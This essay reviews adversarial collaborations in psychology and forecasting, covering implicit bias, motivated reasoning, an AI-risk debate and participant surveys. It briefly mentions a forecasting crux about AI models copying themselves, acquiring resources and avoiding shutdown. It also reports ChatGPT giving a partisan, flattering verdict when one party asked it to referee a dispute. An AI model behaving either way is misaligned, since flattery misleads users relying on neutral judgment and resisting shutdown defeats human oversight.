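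The two teams were also answering slightly different questions. The models that van der Linden's team preferred are the relevant ones for a company planning to show its users a single headline to evaluate. They are less informative about accuracy prompts in general, which the full set of 70 was meant to cover.

### Was the taboos survey adversarial?

The Project's list of primary collaborations also includes a published study of censorship in social science, which looks much less adversarial. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues first interviewed 41 scholars about which research conclusions were taboo. They turned the answers into ten statements, such as that biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people, or that academia discriminates against Black people. They then invited 4,603 psychology professors to take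 a survey about these statements, and 470 answered at least some of the questions.

For every statement, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others that it was false. Those who were more confident that the statements were true reported more self-censorship, so these views may seem rarer in open discussion than they are. Tenured professors feared the consequences of speaking as much as untenured ones. Most professors thought moral concerns did not justify suppressing research. Younger, female and more left-leaning professors were generally more opposed to controversial scholarship.

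The survey does not meet the Project's definition of an adversarial collaboration. Clark and colleagues write that they did not preregister it and that their team "had no consensual hypotheses". They set out to map opinions, and it is hard to see what result would have counted against any of the 13 authors' views. The authors may well have disagreed about the ten statements, but the survey did not test whether those statements were true.

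An opponent might have helped fix the survey's weaker points. Only about one professor in ten responded, and people who censor themselves may be unusually reluctant, or unusually eager, to answer an anonymous survey about it. The researchers found that their sample resembled the wider population in age, gender, politics and academic position, but they concede that the answers were almost certainly not fully representative.

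### A partial result on motivated reasoning

In the collaboration on socially motivated reasoning, a "rationalist" camp held that people judge new information fairly well, while the opposing camp held that they judge it in ways that protect their existing beliefs. Clark told Berger in 2022 that, in the first experiment, people were just as sensitive to the quality of information they did not want to believe as to the quality of information they did not care about. But they also rated the unwelcome information as lower in quality.

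An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose people give a strong study 8 points out of 10 and a weak one 5 when they have no stake in the conclusion, but 6 and 3 when they dislike it. They still rate the strong study three points higher, which fits the rationalists' view, but they take two points off both studies when the conclusion is unwelcome, as the rationalists' opponents would expect.

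Clark's summary gives no sample size or effect size, so readers can't tell from it how large the penalty was. No paper on the study seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### Implicit bias

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) went online in March and reports the results of the Project's study of implicit racial bias. The author list confirms that this is the same study, since it includes Clark, Tetlock and nine of the ten researchers the Project had named.

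Adding reaction-time tests and other indirect measures of racial attitudes to questionnaires improved predictions of discriminatory behavior only slightly. Questionnaires explained about 45% of the variation in behavior on the laboratory tasks, and the indirect measures explained about another 2.5%. There was some evidence that the indirect measures predicted behavior better for people with weaker self-control or less motivation to control prejudice.

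These percentages come from a statistical model that estimates what the relationships would be without measurement error. A person's raw test score would predict less. The correction was large because the tasks measured discrimination unreliably.

Axt and colleagues say that the results can be read optimistically, because the tests detect something that people's own reports miss, or pessimistically, because the questionnaires explained about 18 times as much. All the collaborators agree that the next step is to find out whether implicit attitudes matter in organizations that hold people accountable for their decisions.

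Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and longtime critic of these tests, thinks even the small added contribution depends on a questionable assumption. He explains his objection in *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), on his blog Replication Index. The model combines four indirect tests into one estimate of implicit attitudes, but two of them contribute little, so the estimate comes mainly from two versions of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces with good or bad words. The versions are nearly identical, except that one uses Black and White faces and the other only Black faces.

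A person may score similarly on both versions because of an implicit attitude or because of how they handle this kind of task. The model assumes the task itself contributes nothing to the similarity. When Schimmack dropped this assumption, a model with a single attitude behind both the questionnaires and the indirect tests fitted the data very well. Under another set of assumptions, implicit and explicit attitudes remained distinct, but the correlation between them rose from 0.41 to about 0.74.

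Schimmack also complains that the team included no critic of the tests who was trained in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. If he is right, the adversaries shared a blind spot. His objection bears on whether the remaining 2.5% reflects a separate, implicit kind of prejudice. It doesn't change the larger finding, because questionnaires predicted behavior far better than indirect tests on both his account and the team's.

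Keith Payne and his colleagues offered a different explanation of why individual scores predict so little. Their "Bias of Crowds" model proposes that implicit bias is mainly a feature of situations, such as living in a segregated city, rather than of individuals. In *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, Paul Connor and Ellen Evers argue instead that implicit bias is a trait of individuals that the tests measure badly. They think averages for whole regions look more meaningful because random errors cancel out when researchers combine many scores.

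In *Situational Models of Implicit Bias*, Primbs describes an analysis that he, Connor and others did of data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take the tests. Bias against racial and ethnic minorities was higher at Christmas, while bias against religious and sexual minorities was lower. The situation may have changed people's bias, or different people may have visited the website at Christmas. Primbs and Connor therefore used their Adversarial Collaboration Project award to test the same people at Christmas and again two weeks later. The results did not match the pattern on the website.

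The mismatch weakens the Christmas data as evidence for the model, but one failed prediction about one holiday can't refute the idea. In his CV, Primbs listed the Christmas paper as under review, and the Project listed it as a preprint in December 2025. No journal seems to have published it by late 2026.

### Which questions the adversaries settled

The collaborations made the most progress on strong claims. Their experiments contradict the claim that accuracy prompts have no effect on Republicans. The adversaries in the implicit bias study also agree that questionnaires predicted discrimination better than indirect tests did, at least in the laboratory. The dispute about rigidity narrowed but did not end. A large gap between conservatives and liberals in how they respond to evidence now looks unlikely, but both sides can still defend a modest version of their position.

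The remaining question was usually whether a small effect mattered. More data of the same kind will not answer it, because the adversaries already agree on roughly how large the effects are. They would have to name a purpose, such as changing a hiring policy or choosing a prompt for a social network, and agree on how large an effect that purpose requires.

A newer collaboration got a clearer answer to an easier question. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a set of pictures. Two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the minority in the pictures is also a minority where the viewer lives. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues including Clark and Tetlock used large language models to extract each camp's claims and draft possible experiments, which the researchers then refined.

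The team ran two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. The overestimate was larger when the minority in the faces was also the minority in the participants' community, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their procedure with an adversarial collaboration that used no AI, so the language models may have contributed little to this convergence. It probably helped that the camps disagreed about whether an effect existed under a specific condition, which an experiment can test directly.

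## Does the method change minds or improve research?

People who finish an adversarial collaboration tend to rate the research above their other work, but none of those surveyed said the results favored the other side. The main evidence comes from Isch and colleagues, who contacted all 87 people involved in the 18 projects they found. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects took part, 24 by written survey and five by interview.

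### What the participants reported

Some participants had never read their adversary's work beforehand, some knew it by reputation, and others were close colleagues of their adversary. Many joined because two teams had published conflicting results. One participant thought the format would make the paper easier to publish, and another joined because other people were doing most of the work.

Most participants found the collaboration harder than an ordinary project of similar size, largely because agreeing on definitions and methods took so long. But several thought the effort worthwhile. Having to justify each choice showed them which ones another team might consider arbitrary. Agreeing at the outset on what made a good study also spared them a later argument over data that only one side had collected. Isch and colleagues suggest that this early work speeds up peer review, but they did not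 measure review times.

Participants most often reported no conflict with their adversaries. One recalled that surprising results sometimes prompted "mild defensiveness", which the team overcame with "copious amounts of coffee and cake". A majority rated the work as higher in quality than their other projects, and nobody rated it lower. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of them only under particular circumstances, such as with a carefully chosen partner. One would not, and one had retired and did not answer.

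The answers about belief change are harder to interpret. The survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a reported change was not necessarily the respondent's own. Isch and colleagues classed about 34% of the answers as reporting a change, 24% as reporting none and 41% as complicated. Those who reported a change said both sides had moved about equally or the adversary had moved toward them. Five complained that their adversary had not moved far enough.

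Isch and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why nobody said the results favored their opponent. People whose theories did badly may have ignored the survey, the results may have been mixed, or participants may have read mixed results in their own favor. A moderator of several collaborations supported the second explanation. The moderator had never seen anyone entirely change their mind, but thought the results so far had not warranted it. But mixed results can't be the whole explanation, because some participants should then have thought the evidence leaned slightly toward the other side, and none did.

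A team discovered that one of its own analytical decisions had partly caused the contradiction it had set out to explain. Many participants also became more skeptical of behavioral science in general, which is a change of mind about the research literature, not about their own theories. One now believes that a considerable number of experiments are designed to support an argument.

### What the survey cannot show

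The survey reached only people who had finished or nearly finished a project, so it can't show how often adversarial collaborations collapse or how bitter the failures are. Isch and colleagues also contacted the members of the one abandoned collaboration they had found, but none replied. Other collaborations probably failed without leaving any published record.

The participants also judged their own work, and after months of extra effort, people may want to believe the result was better. Two of the survey's three authors, Clark and Tetlock, founded the Project, and Clark coauthored two of the papers whose authors they contacted. The third author, Calvin Isch, collected and analyzed the answers, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

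Isch and colleagues recommend that researchers survey adversaries before and after a project and use more objective measures of quality. A comparison group would help even more. Researchers could list active disputes, offer a moderator and funding to a randomly chosen half, and track both halves, including any collaborations that were abandoned. They could then compare how much the adversaries' confidence in their positions changed and whether independent laboratories could replicate the findings. Without this comparison, researchers cannot tell whether the method improves research or whether careful, open-minded researchers are more willing to try it.

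### Twenty-two people argue about AI risk

One project that Tetlock helped run did record participants' beliefs before and after. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

The Institute had held a larger tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suggested that the two sides had not engaged enough or understood each other's arguments, so the Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject.

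The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The Institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

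The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator. They had to summarize each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts of catastrophe. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

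| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

*Estimated chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, April–May 2023.*

The participants made these forecasts shortly after the release of GPT-4 and might give very different numbers today. Even at the end, every skeptic gave a lower figure than every member of the concerned group.

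The medians moved slightly closer, but the debate explains little of the movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously, which they could have learned from the news. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

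### Why the two camps barely converged

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the camps had misunderstood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each camp's account of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents wrote. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group.

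Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the Institute collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The forecasts of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show why even this question would do little to bring the camps together. By the Institute's measure, they were the median pair for this question. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators did find these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, so they would disagree more. If evaluators did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's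 would hardly move. Both thought the second outcome more likely. On average, they could expect the answer to narrow their gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one.

The answers to other questions would probably push the camps further apart. One was whether at least three of five prominent AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. The concerned group would find this very reassuring, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. The two camps largely distrusted each other's analyses, so they also disagreed about whose change of mind should count as evidence.

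The two camps were closer on the distant future. The median forecast in each was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

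Rosenberg and colleagues also point to differences in worldview. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The result suggests that patient, well-moderated discussion may not be enough to produce agreement. But it is a weak test of adversarial collaboration as Clark and Tetlock define it, because the two camps had no joint experiment to learn from. They named events that would change their minds, but it would take years to find out whether most of those events would happen. In the study of minority faces, by contrast, the camps' confidence converged after they saw the results of two experiments.

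The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. It finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so neither group can cite a better record as a reason to trust its forecast for 2100.

### Who will agree to take part?

In 2022 Clark told Berger that scholars who care about truth should join an adversarial collaboration whenever their research contradicts someone else's. Three years later, she and her coauthors on the survey described the method more modestly, as a targeted way to resolve certain debates, suited to people with the right temperament and to genuine, well-defined disagreements. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because nearly everything known about the method comes from people who chose to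 try it.

Vlasceanu, Reinero and Van Bavel (2022) had already discussed the method's benefits and its "boundary conditions", or limits, in *Adversarial Collaborations in Behavioral Science*, which appeared in the same journal and year as *Keep your enemies close*. *The road less traveled* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) defended the method in that journal, arguing that understanding adversaries is "hard but smarter than ignoring them". Van Bavel joined the Project's own studies, so he evidently did not see the limits as a reason to avoid the method.

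Ferguson objects that most opponents will never get that far. In his exchange with Clark and Ferguson, Jussim largely accepts this as a description of academic life. To Ferguson, calling for adversarial collaboration can seem a bit like arguing that humans should stop fighting wars. He says that fear of humiliation pervades academic publishing, and that scientists would need much more freedom to be wrong. He also asks why people would work with someone they consider morally wrong if the result might support the "wrong" policy.

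Jussim replies that he and Clark are saying how scientists ought to behave, and that practical difficulties don't refute an ideal. He adds that reformers called for open data and preregistration for years or decades with little success before those practices suddenly spread. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because an adversarial collaboration needs an opponent's consent, while a researcher can preregister a study alone.

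Jussim's own experience also fits Ferguson's account. In 2005 a team led by Robert McCrae reported that national stereotypes were completely inaccurate. Jussim had published many findings that social stereotypes were often accurate, and McCrae invited him to collaborate. Two of their three papers found that stereotypes about age and sex were highly accurate, and the third again found almost no accuracy in national stereotypes. But Jussim says he took the invitation as a sign that there would be no intractable hostility, and he saw no political agenda in McCrae's earlier work. The case shows that people who already respect each other can work together well, which Ferguson never denied.

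Tetlock's worry about unequal standards of proof would remain even if hostile camps agreed to work together. Suppose two researchers agree that a hiring test is 60% likely to be unfair. One wants to abandon it because he thinks using an unfair test is a serious wrong, while the other wants to keep it until the evidence is stronger. They could collect data together for years and still disagree about what to do. Written predictions would make it harder for either of them to change their standard of proof after seeing the results, but they could still disagree about whether keeping an unfair test is worse than abandoning a fair one.

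Still, the method can address politically charged questions. *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* reports an adversarial collaboration on whether liberal bias has made psychology less reliable. The team took 194 original articles that other researchers had tried to replicate. Doctoral students in one study and members of the public in another rated how liberal or conservative each abstract was. Findings with a liberal slant replicated about as well as those with a conservative slant, regardless of the raters' own politics. The team found modest evidence that research with a stronger slant in either direction was less replicable.

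This question was political, but it had a measurable answer that both sides could accept. Tetlock's doubt applies most strongly where the parties can't agree on what evidence would be enough. Those parties are also the least likely to sign up, so successful collaborations provide little evidence about them.

### Are the results too indecisive?

In *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations*, a 2026 post on his blog, Schimmack says more bluntly that the few existing collaborations have failed to overcome human bias, and that the collaborators often agree only that "more research is needed". He wants science to declare winners so that a field can move on. However, he doesn't name any of these collaborations, and his example is instead a quarrel on another blog about a statistical method he helped develop.

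Schimmack, one of the two parties to the dispute, asked ChatGPT to referee it. It wrote a mock soccer report that gave him a 5–4 victory and named him man of the match. Schimmack argues that an AI makes a good referee because it has no stake in who wins. But the report addressed him as "you", advised him not to reply to his opponent again, and invited him to bring any new simulations "here first", as an adviser to one side would. In a fairer test, both parties would have agreed on the instructions, and the opponent would also have asked for a verdict to see whether it changed.

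Isch and colleagues answer the general charge by arguing that many social science theories hold under some conditions and not others, so it is a mistake to expect a single winner. One of their participants disliked the idea that a dispute has only two sides. The argument is a fair defense of mixed results, but people could also use it to excuse a theory that is simply wrong. Isch and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas are surely inaccurate, and they know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. They suspect that researchers with weak theories avoid taking part.

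Searching for a test that everyone accepts may make results less decisive. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration on rival theories of consciousness. When theories are meant to explain different things, an experiment may test one directly while the others need extra assumptions to make any prediction. The adversaries may then compromise on a question that is peripheral to all the theories. A theory that fails such a test loses little credibility, because its supporters can blame the extra assumptions.

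A longer program could help, because the adversaries can follow one compromise with a more demanding test. In *How Do Scientific Views Change?*, Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) describe such a collaboration among three laboratories in different countries that held different theories of working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind at once. The laboratories ran a series of joint studies on how well people remember letters while doing arithmetic, and how this changes with age.

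### What it costs

Adversarial collaborations already take a lot of time and effort, and longer programs would take more. Isch and colleagues concede that the method may slow the pace of science and make researchers less willing to make strong claims. They say that whether this is a drawback depends on what one wants from science.

The participants disagreed about whether the results get the attention they deserve. One said the collaboration was "much more impactful" than other projects. Another expected people who like "nice easy experiments" that support their existing beliefs to ignore the work. Isch and colleagues did not compare citations, so it isn't clear which outcome is more typical.

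They also did not estimate the resources the disputes would have consumed without a collaboration. An adversarial collaboration seems to require more resources than one ordinary study, but it may require fewer than two laboratories would use publishing contradictory papers for ten years. It saves those resources only if the laboratories then stop contradicting each other, or at least begin to argue about something new.
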